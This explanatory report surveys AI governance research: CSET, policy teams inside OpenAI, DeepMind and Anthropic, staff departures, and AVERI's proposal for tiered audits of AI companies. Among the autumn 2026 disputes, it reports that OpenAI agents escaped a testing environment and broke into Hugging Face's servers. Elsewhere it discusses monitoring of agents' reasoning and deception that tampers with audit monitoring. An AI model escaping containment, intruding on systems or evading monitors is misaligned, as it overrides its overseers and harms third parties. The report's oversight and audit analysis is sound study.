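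That range matters because a project that costs $10 million on the best chips would cost $100 million at ten times the price, which a rich government could easily pay, but $10 billion at a thousand times the price.

Khan and Mann then pointed out that the United States and a small number of allied democracies dominated the complicated supply chain for making the chips. If these countries agreed on export controls, they could make advanced AI much more expensive for China without having to stop Chinese engineers from learning how it works.

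Other CSET researchers put this argument into a framework called the "AI triad" of computing power, algorithms and data. An engineer can email an algorithm across a border, and people can copy data almost as easily. But tens of thousands of chips have to travel as cargo, and only a few factories can make them. Computing power is therefore the easiest of the three for a government to control.

Another early CSET paper argued that America and its allies should want China to keep relying on them for the most advanced chips. But a country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own. This makes it difficult to choose what to restrict, because controls on chips hurt China sooner, while controls on chipmaking machines keep it dependent for longer. A government that wants both has to refuse to sell China chips and stop it from building its own industry.

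CSET's researchers sometimes argued against new restrictions. Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt pointed out that American chip companies depended on foreign graduates, and argued that large new limits on immigration would make it harder to bring advanced chipmaking back to the United States.

Khan, who later worked on export controls in the White House and the Commerce Department, believes the timing helped. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *The Case for DUV Controls*, he says CSET's researchers had "all the time in the world" to prepare ideas before officials needed them. He also likes studying supply chains because they are predictable. Someone who knows which factory needs which machine can work out what will happen if deliveries stop.

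The effect of fewer chips on AI itself is much harder to predict. Khan estimated that American models were roughly eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but said researchers still did not understand the reasons well. American companies train larger models, which supports the argument he made in 2020. Chinese companies have also improved their models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones, and nobody has measured well how much that helps.

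### From Matheny to Toner

Matheny still led CSET at the time of the January 2021 grant, but Murdick had succeeded him by the time CSET announced the $42 million. Open Philanthropy had warned that it might reconsider if Matheny left, but it evidently decided that the organisation could manage without him.

Toner took over from Murdick on 2 September 2025, with the title Interim Executive Director. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and served on OpenAI's board. CSET still called her "Interim" when she testified to a Senate committee on 22 April 2026. Her CSET profile now lists her as Executive Director, so the post apparently became permanent later that year.

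CSET had stopped growing by the time she took over. It quotes her describing a "50-person team" in 2025, and it had already reported more than 50 full-time staff when it announced the $42 million. It had started big and stayed at about the size its founding money allowed, while GovAI grew quickly over the same years from a much smaller base.

CSET's researchers work in teams on military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, governance and the workforce. Another team, Peer Watch, follows China's efforts to acquire foreign technology and to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

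After reviewing CSET's strategy in 2025, Toner and her colleagues decided to do more work on the American and Chinese technology industries, and to continue studying how the American government can use AI responsibly for national security. They also started Project ATLAS, which uses language models to organise scientific papers and find new areas of research. Another priority was frontier AI and what its progress means for security and governance, which brings CSET closer to GovAI's main subject.

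CSET had already begun that work with a private workshop in July 2025 on using AI to automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp disagreement about this kind of automation. Some experts think that AI systems could take over the whole process of developing their successors, and that progress might then accelerate until people could no longer understand or control the results. Others think that AI is just another software tool, like those researchers have used for decades.

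The workshop left the question open, but its organisers recorded where the two sides agreed and which data might show who was right. This is useful to officials, who need to know what to measure before experts agree. If they wait for agreement, they may have little time left to act. CSET said at the time that AI companies discussed the subject constantly, while policymakers hardly discussed it at all.

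### What the security view adds and leaves out

GovAI and CSET often study the same technology for different readers. A GovAI researcher studying a powerful new model will probably ask how its developer should test it and who should check the results. A CSET researcher is more likely to ask how soon a Chinese company could match it, whether a spy could steal it, or whether the US military could rely on it.

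CSET's focus on national security affects its arguments as well as the subjects it studies. In 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, three CSET researchers argued in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, that this would hold back American innovation and endanger national security. Someone mainly worried about accidents could have opposed the idea because states might protect people from dangerous systems. CSET's argument is more likely to persuade a member of Congress who dislikes regulation and worries about China.

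CSET's security research also provides evidence that GovAI's work has mostly lacked, such as what the Chinese army is trying to buy. Any proposal for an international agreement on AI depends partly on what the other side is doing, and CSET has staff who can research this.

CSET has also studied accidents, publishing a series that explains problems in AI safety, including how to make a system accurately report its uncertainty. Its researchers have examined how rival governments could show that their statements about AI are sincere, such as by making commitments that would be damaging to break. This work is close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for in 2019.

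But competition with China takes up far more of CSET's recent work. Its first spring symposium, in 2025, was called *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*. The title presents winning as the goal, although CSET's founding donor had warned that officials already thought too much about superiority and too little about accidents. An analyst who starts from that goal can measure America's lead well without asking whether the race is making both countries less safe. CSET also pays little attention to people outside the two countries, except as allies, suppliers or customers.

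## What do policy research teams inside AI companies do?

Policy researchers at AI companies study many of the same questions as GovAI and CSET, such as which abilities of a new model are dangerous, how AI will affect jobs and what governments should require of developers. They can see models and company data that outsiders can't, and they can talk to the executives who decide when to release a product. But their employer can limit what they publish, and can move or close their team.

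### How policy research differs from lobbying and technical safety

Suppose a company finds that its next model is much better than the last one at designing viruses. Its technical safety staff try to make the model refuse dangerous requests, then test those safeguards by trying to break them. Its policy researchers ask who could misuse the model, how long laboratories and hospitals would need to prepare, and whether the company should delay the release or warn a government. Its lobbyists tell legislators which rules for such models the company would support.

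Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, separates these jobs most clearly. Its Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, handles subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls and protecting households from higher electricity bills. The staff of the Anthropic Institute, led by Jack Clark, are supposed to investigate questions and report what they find. Clark was on OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. Anthropic's *Research* page also lists separate teams for alignment and interpretability.

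| Company | Policy research | Official positions and lobbying | Technical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strategic Futures, Economic Research | Global Affairs | Preparedness, alignment researchers |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety and Governance | DeepMind's policy team, with Google's | AI safety, Gemini safety and alignment teams |
| Anthropic | Anthropic Institute | Public Policy | Alignment, Interpretability |

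In practice the jobs overlap. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which is part of the Institute, tests models for dangerous abilities, which requires engineers. OpenAI's economists are close to the people who argue the company's case. The company announced its first chief economist under the heading "Global Affairs" (OpenAI, 2024) and used the same heading for its official positions on child safety, energy and other subjects (OpenAI, 2026).

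Companies also publish policy papers that could be mistaken for research. In April 2026 OpenAI issued *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a twelve-page paper on how governments should prepare for AI that outperforms the smartest people. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the paper proposes a public fund that would pay every citizen a share of the returns from AI, higher taxes on large capital gains, and trials of a 32-hour week at full pay. It does not explain who would finance the fund.

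Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, compares OpenAI's paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of frontier models and reports of incidents. The paper recommends versions of both, but OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to a state making such rules, or to the details, rather than to the aims. Even so, OpenAI would have had to obey the bill but can ignore its own paper.

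### OpenAI's Policy Research team

Miles Brundage joined OpenAI's Policy team in 2018 as a research scientist, after earning a doctorate on the social side of science and technology and holding a postdoctoral position at Oxford. He became Head of Policy Research and later Senior Advisor for AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness. His account of the work, and of why he gave it up, is the fullest published from inside one of these teams.

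In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage credits his teams with starting OpenAI's external red teaming programme. In external red teaming, a company gives outside specialists access to a model before releasing it and asks them to try to make it do something harmful. A chemist, for example, might test how much the model helps with making a nerve agent. If the model gives useful help, the company can strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model or delay its release.

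His teams also led the work on the first several system cards, which are documents that developers publish with a model to describe the risks testers looked for, what they found and what the developer did about it. Outsiders can read one and object that the tests were too easy or that an obvious danger is missing.

These were unusually practical results for policy researchers. GovAI could publish a paper recommending that companies let outsiders test their models, but it then had to persuade a company to do it, whereas Brundage and his colleagues could set up the tests themselves. They also published more ordinary research on AI agents, compute, the regulation of frontier AI, and the social effects of language models.

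By 2024 the team was called AGI Readiness, and Brundage was advising executives and the board. He asked whether OpenAI was ready to handle increasingly powerful AI and whether the rest of the world was, including whether it was ready to regulate OpenAI. In October 2024 he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world wasn't either. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this, and he distinguished it from the question of whether OpenAI and the world were on course to be ready in time.

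### Why Brundage left

Brundage resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team at the same time. He left partly because he had no time for several subjects he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if it came from outside the industry.

The limits on publishing made this worse. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many colleagues reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and considered some constraints reasonable in industry, but for him the constraints had become too much.

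He also wanted to be less biased. People find it hard to judge an organisation impartially when they work with its staff every day, and Brundage was sure some bias had entered his own analysis despite his efforts. He added that the public is right to question policy ideas from people with a financial interest in them. If an OpenAI employee warned that AI was improving quickly and governments should hurry, listeners could dismiss it as advertising.

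Finally, he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they should do, and he believed he could do more from outside the company to help the world prepare.

None of this is an accusation that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. Brundage thanked OpenAI's leaders in his post and called it one of the most valuable places that most people could work. In an uglier case the year before, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, berated Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board as well as at CSET, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). Toner was a director, so OpenAI's researchers could reasonably wonder how much criticism he would accept from employees.

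Others had left OpenAI before Brundage. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts eight people known for their safety concerns who left in the first months of 2024. Most did technical work, but they included Cullen O'Keefe, the policy researcher previously at GovAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher. Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when AGI was near, and that he gave up equity so he could criticise the company later.

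Brundage planned to do research and advocacy in the nonprofit sector, and went on to found AVERI, an institute focused on auditing AI companies. OpenAI had offered to support his next project with money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review the results before publication. When he announced his departure, he hadn't decided whether to accept. Early access would help anyone studying frontier AI, but he feared taking it might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

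The economists on his old team, formerly a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The rest joined various other teams, and some projects went to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building to promote OpenAI's stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone.

Within two years of closing AGI Readiness, OpenAI also closed Mission Alignment, which had inherited some of that team's projects, and lost Achiam, who ran it. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI moved Mission Alignment's seven members elsewhere in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. By July he was leaving the company, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. He told staff that no single incident had prompted the move, and he planned to keep working on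 safe AI outside the major companies. Universities can close centres too, but Oxford took several years to close FHI.

### What OpenAI studies now

OpenAI's Economic Research team, which Chatterji still led in August 2026, concentrates on measurement. OpenAI's *Research and analysis* page offers country reports, figures on how people use ChatGPT at work and elsewhere, and studies of adoption and productivity in companies. Visitors can download much of the data and read how the team produced it. The data is useful because only OpenAI can count what ChatGPT's users do. But most of the subjects are ones a company selling AI would be happy to discuss, and the page does not list job losses among them.

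Some of the team's economists had complained about this. Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on WIRED's reporting. WIRED's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish some kinds of work, and that at least one other economist had left.

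OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous analysis, including of where AI causes disruption. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a memo to staff in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world". He argued that because OpenAI puts the technology into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the results and build solutions.

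It is sensible for a company to want to present problems together with solutions, but this is awkward for its researchers. An economist might find that AI is reducing the hiring of young programmers and have no idea what to do about it. A university would publish the finding so that other people could start looking for remedies, but a company might delay publication.

In July 2026 OpenAI started another policy team, Strategic Futures, which reports to Kwon. Its head is Dean Ball, formerly a senior AI adviser at the White House and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, calls him a policy operator, not a researcher. But Ball had been writing about AI policy for years, and his team's remit covers catastrophic risk, jobs, self-improving AI, and relations between AI companies, governments and society.

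The team works on public policy, such as proposals for legislation, and on how OpenAI governs itself. Ball cared especially about the second. In *That Untravell'd World*, the post that told readers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, about the job, he argued that AI companies will shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and may make some of them alone. He thought his ideas about such companies would stay abstract until he saw one from the inside. He added that this followed from his own career, and that other people could do good policy work outside AI companies.

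Ball made his independence a condition of taking the job. He doesn't need OpenAI's approval for what he writes in his newsletter, on X or in his forthcoming book, though he can't reveal confidential plans and may have to stay silent about lawsuits. He said he expected few sharp disagreements with OpenAI's leaders because they share many of his aims. The company can easily grant this freedom while he mostly agrees with it, so the terms won't be tested until he disagrees. They also apply only to him and don't cover what his staff can publish.

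The team's first publications are essays. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, argues that the most serious long-run danger is the concentration of power. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines could do the fighting and administration, and data centres could supply the revenue, a government might keep power without most citizens' consent, even if it still held elections.

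Ball argues that the balance of power would also be wrong if any malicious person could easily harm millions, so he does not conclude that everyone should have equal control of everything. He wants a system in which no small group can dominate the rest, and in which investigators can trace an AI system's high-stakes actions to a responsible person or organisation. He also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and admits that his principles are in tension.

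Ball's argument applies to OpenAI as much as to governments, and he says that no company should control the economy. He does not say what OpenAI would have to give up to prevent that. OpenAI states in a notice above the essay that the views are Ball's own. It does the same for *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which adapts a Harvard lecture on how people can keep control of their institutions as AI improves. The notice gives Ball more freedom, but it also means that OpenAI hasn't promised to do anything he recommends.

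### Google DeepMind's governance team

Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Before he joined in 2021, he informally advised Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, and Shane Legg, another of its founders. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected to be more useful inside the company, where he could understand the decisions the two men faced and advise people below them.

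His team was still quite small at the time of that interview. It has three parts:

- Frontier safety tests models for dangerous abilities, forecasts when such abilities will arrive and plans how to reduce the risks.
- Frontier governance advises on norms, regulations and institutions.
- Frontier planning looks further ahead, at what might change on the way to AGI.

The forecasts give DeepMind more time to prepare than testing finished models alone, which may leave only weeks. If the team expects a model to become good at breaking into computer networks within a year, engineers can use that year to prepare safeguards while policy staff decide whom to warn.

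The safety work led to the team's most important publication, Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Like OpenAI's early system cards, it shows the public something about how a company makes decisions, and it came from people a university might have classed as social scientists. Dafoe's team relies on the technical safety teams, Google's policy staff and others for much of its work, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which of DeepMind's decisions the team has influenced.

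Dafoe gave two reasons for thinking that an adviser inside a company can matter. He believes that in critical moments a great deal depends on the character of a few individuals and the ideas people bring to the discussion. He also thinks it worthwhile to strengthen leaders who have good judgement and take safety seriously, and he considers Hassabis and Legg impressive on both counts. As their employee, he is not an impartial judge, although he formed this opinion before they hired him.

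In his earlier academic work, Dafoe studied technological determinism, the idea that technology develops and changes society in ways people can't easily control. He argued that military and economic competition often forces a society to adopt a technology, because any group that refuses it loses ground to the groups that don't. AI companies face the same pressure. If Hassabis wanted to delay a model for six months and DeepMind's rivals did not want to delay theirs, even excellent advice might gain only a short delay.

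Dafoe would presumably answer that people should look for points where intervening has a lasting effect, and he thinks the development of AGI offers some. If he is right about that, he is well placed to intervene. But if competition leaves executives little choice, researchers would do better to work on rules that bind every company, which they can do from GovAI.

### The Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* reports that the institute had about 30 people. The teams are the Frontier Red Team; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI and how it affects them; and a group of economists. Clark took the title Head of Public Benefit.

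New recruits came from the institutions that had built the field. Anton Korinek, who was on GovAI's first core team after it left Oxford, took leave from the University of Virginia to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig had researched AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI. Matt Botvinick, a former senior research director at DeepMind, joined to lead work on AI and the rule of law.

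Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May, dividing it into four areas.

Economic diffusion is about who adopts AI and who gains from it. One question is what happens to the size of companies if three people can do work that used to take 300. Another is where senior lawyers will come from if AI does the tasks that junior lawyers learn from. The agenda also includes the question of whether AI companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in one industry, much as a central bank uses interest rates to control inflation.

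In its research on threats and resilience, the Institute asks how defenders could keep up when AI can advance in months but regulators and insurers take years to respond. It also asks whether a crisis involving AI would need a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, perhaps between a company and a government or between two companies.

Under the heading "AI systems in the wild", researchers study what happens when large numbers of people consult the same few models and whether people who rely on AI lose the ability to think critically. They also study AI agents, and suggest that the law of abandoned ships might help courts deal with agents that run unsupervised.

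AI-driven research and development is the use of AI to help build better AI. The Institute wants to measure how fast this is progressing and design a "fire drill" for company leaders, boards and governments. It also asks at what points people could slow a runaway acceleration, and whether governments or companies should have the power to do so.

The answers to several of these questions could cost Anthropic money. For example, a finding that governments should be able to slow AI research would support restricting its main business. The agenda leaves out whether Anthropic should train its next model at all, a question that researchers at an independent institute can raise more comfortably.

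The teams already publish a good deal. The economists produce the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI across countries and occupations. Anthropic's *Economics* page also lists scenarios for the economy and a study of agents that trade for people. Nearly 81,000 Claude users explained what they want from AI and what they fear in a study that Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes as the largest of its kind. No university could easily have reached so many people. But the participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, so the study can't show what people who avoid AI think of the technology.

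Anthropic has also released data for outside researchers studying how people use Claude. This reduces one of the main problems with company research, which is that nobody else can check it. Outsiders can now look for patterns that Anthropic's staff missed or did not want to emphasise, but only in the data that Anthropic selected.

Anthropic says the Institute will influence the company's decisions as well as inform the public. The Institute might persuade Anthropic to share data it would otherwise keep private, or to change how it releases a model that could help hackers. Anthropic also expects the Institute's work to inform its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees whose job is to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees need such information, but if most of it comes from the company's own employees, they will know less about problems those employees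 overlook.

### Should researchers work inside AI companies?

Anthropic has long argued that effective safety research requires close contact with the most advanced models, and in its agenda it extends the argument to research on security, jobs and society. The argument is strongest for information that companies keep internal. Outsiders can often learn most of what a model can do by testing it after release, but they would need the company's records to find out how much faster its engineers work with AI, or how often its agents break rules during internal testing.

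Brundage thought people could exaggerate the value of access. He expected to lose some information by leaving, but in 2024 he saw no large gap between what the companies had and what they sold to the public. He also thought public evidence was enough to show that governments should act quickly. But he found that people inside the industry felt the pace of progress more strongly than people outside, and he wasn't sure why.

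The other main reason to join an AI company is to influence it. Laws leave many decisions about frontier AI to the developers, and Brundage thought this made each employee's contribution to a company's culture especially important. The best evidence that employees can have such influence is the red teaming programme and the system cards, which changed how OpenAI released its models.

For these reasons he did not advise everyone to leave OpenAI as he had. He thought policy research benefits from being done outside AI companies more often than technical safety or security work does, because policy researchers have to be free to recommend rules their employer dislikes. A security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model needs public trust less. He still wanted some people inside OpenAI to argue for good policies.

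### The disputes of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was about what employees may tell outsiders, so it also matters to policy researchers.

In July, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

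Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, one of the best ways to catch them misbehaving. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from speaking openly. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, their letter also said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material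 before sharing it.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a very different account in a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the three researchers that companies must preserve the ability to monitor their models, and said they were completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

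OpenAI has not described the breach, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because someone whose job is to help an investigator may well share something that a manager thinks should have stayed secret. But an employee who hears that three colleagues broke the rules, but not how, has good reason to tell the next investigator less.

By then David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

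Bengio's advice is much broader than Brundage's. If enough safety-minded employees followed it, the companies would lose expertise they need and might have to change to get it back. Or they might hire replacements who worry less, and then nobody involved in release decisions would argue for a delay. Which outcome is more likely depends on how hard these people are to replace. A company would struggle to replace dozens of experienced safety researchers at once, but it could lose a small policy team without delaying a release.

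OpenAI says it will place outside assessors inside the company, which could give a few people an insider's access without making them employees. Their independence will depend on the contracts, especially on whether OpenAI can end the contracts early and who decides what the assessors may publish.

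## How many other institutes appeared, and how large is the field now?

Most of the institutes that followed GovAI and CSET took on narrower work, such as legal analysis or working out how outsiders should audit an AI company. The most detailed public count suggests about 500 people worked on AI governance and related advocacy in 2025. That figure is rough, and the list behind it omits several institutes that belong on it.

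### Law, chips and audits

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) studies questions such as what powers regulators already have and who should pay when an AI system causes damage. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) traces the institute to discussions in 2019. LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, and its core staff grew from 20 to 28 that year. One team works on American law, another works on EU law, and a third, Legal Frontiers, prepares for problems that courts and legislatures have barely dealt with. Its director of research, Cullen O'Keefe, came to the field through GovAI and OpenAI.

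In LawAI's main paper of 2025, O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should build "law-following AI" agents that refuse illegal actions, even on a user's orders. If a manager told such an agent to delete records that a court had ordered the company to keep, the agent would refuse, as an honest employee should.

LawAI's American team often works to much shorter deadlines. When Congress considered using a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI, the team argued that the plan might break the Byrd Rule, which limits what senators can put in such a bill. The team then briefed congressional staff before the vote.

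The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) writes mainly for policymakers in Washington. According to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025), it hired ten people that year and published eight major reports, including some on AI agents and the security of data centres. CSET's researchers had explained in 2020 why export controls on chips might work. IAPS's researchers later collected evidence that smugglers were taking substantial quantities of AI chips into China despite the controls, and recommended ways to tighten them.

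Oxford University still has an AI governance group, even though GovAI left in 2021 and FHI closed in 2024. Robert Trager, a member of GovAI's first core team after the move, directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He and two others there helped write the most detailed proposal so far for auditing AI companies.

RAND is much older than the field and added AI to its existing work for government. Lennart Heim, who moved there from GovAI, wrote a paper on compute thresholds with LawAI's director and two others. Rules with such a threshold apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This lets a regulator ignore thousands of small developers, but a company might try to stay just below the threshold.

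The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) focuses on audits. Miles Brundage co-founded it in 2025 and launched it publicly in January 2026 with a team of seven. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that it was raising money for 14 staff over two years.

China also has several organisations of this kind. Stephen McAleese, who has twice counted the people working on AI safety, lists the China AI Safety and Development Association as founded in 2025, with about ten staff, and Concordia AI as founded in 2020, with about eight. IAPS researchers studied the association to learn how it deals with pressures at home and growing tension abroad over the risks of frontier AI.

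As in 2020, some people work for several institutes at once. Patricia Paskov is AVERI's director of standards, an adjunct researcher at RAND and an affiliate of the Oxford Martin initiative, according to a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. LawAI's board includes Trager and GovAI's Jonas Freund.

### AVERI's proposal for audits

Brundage started AVERI because nobody was forcing AI companies to let outsiders check their safety work. He told Kahn that independent laboratories test even the batteries in vacuum cleaners, so that buyers don't have to trust the manufacturer. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that will work out what a good audit requires, build tools for auditors and run a few pilot projects. It does not want to become a large auditing firm.

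The institute launched alongside a long paper by 48 people, including four from GovAI. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best standards. Asking companies to publish more would not be enough, because some details have to stay secret. A full description of a model's safeguards, for example, could help someone defeat them.

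The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, systems behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms that develop as people use AI, such as emotional dependence. They would not be designed to cover structural risks, such as a society losing skills because it relies on AI, so a company could pass every audit and still contribute to some of the problems that most worry governance researchers.

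Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one product can give a misleading result. An auditor might find a public chatbot safe while the company's own engineers use a stronger model with fewer safeguards. A company might also protect its product well but leave the servers that store the model exposed, letting a thief copy the model and run it without safeguards. Even a correct finding can become outdated within days if someone changes a filter or connects the model to a new tool. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions change.

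The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much trust to put in an audit.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some confidential information about it | Abilities that take great skill to draw out, and anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
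| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some internals of the main systems, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
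| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a company secretly trains a dangerous model. At level 1 the auditors take the company's word for what it has trained, so they would probably never find out about it. At level 2 they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get, but the secret model could be in a part of the company they didn't sample.

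Level 3 auditors compare the company's computing power with the uses it reports, which should reveal any large undeclared training run. At level 4, they assume the company may be trying to deceive them. Several separate teams check the chips and the records, and employees can earn rewards for reporting hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues think such checks may be necessary if America and China ever agree on safety standards, since neither would trust the other's claims.

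They recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. They thought level 1 was already possible and level 2 would be possible by mid-2026. Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if companies, governments and donors invested heavily. They described their cost estimates as very uncertain, and nobody has carried out a level 4 audit that could test them.

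Testing in 2026 often did not reach even level 1. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that AVERI's staff helped write, says evaluators often need at least 20. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a stricter one for full audits.

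OpenAI then offered some evaluators more access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. This access could bring their work closer to level 2. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised.

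Researchers from Apollo, METR and Transluce also helped write AVERI's proposal. They know the practical problems better than almost anyone, but their organisations would probably get more work if every frontier developer needed an audit.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless governments or others have further tools. Her colleague Matt O'Shaughnessy says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that if the law requires an assessment, companies tend to do the minimum to comply, and assessors may find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes.

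Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They say audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them, and they worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. They propose a body that would inspect the auditors and could take away their accreditation for poor work, modelled on the one America created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This would help deal with careless auditors, but someone would still need the power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed its audit.

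There may also be too few auditors. The head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR there were only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. METR has been struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* AI companies want many of the same people and can pay them more. Brundage proposes building teams of accountants, security testers, academics and AI specialists, so that no single person needs every skill.

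### How many people work in the field?

McAleese has made the most detailed public count of people working on AI safety. He counts full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time on it count as one. His non-technical group covers policy, governance and advocacy, so it includes campaigners as well as researchers.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | about 300 | about 600 | 26% |
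| Non-technical work | about 100 | about 500 | 71% |
| Total | about 400 | about 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates are calculated assuming steady growth over three years. Non-technical work grew fivefold, which is about 71 per cent a year because the cube root of five is about 1.71.

McAleese found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He then guessed how many people at each one worked on AI safety, based on its website, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its publications. His guesses for the largest institutes can differ a good deal from the official numbers. For example, he gives CSET 20 FTEs although it has about 50 staff, presumably because many of them work on other subjects.

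His 2025 list includes the year each organisation was founded, which makes it possible to check the 71 per cent. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. Twenty-five of these organisations existed by the end of 2022, and they account for 294 FTEs. If the earlier count of 100 was complete, those 25 organisations averaged four people each in 2022 and have nearly tripled in size since.

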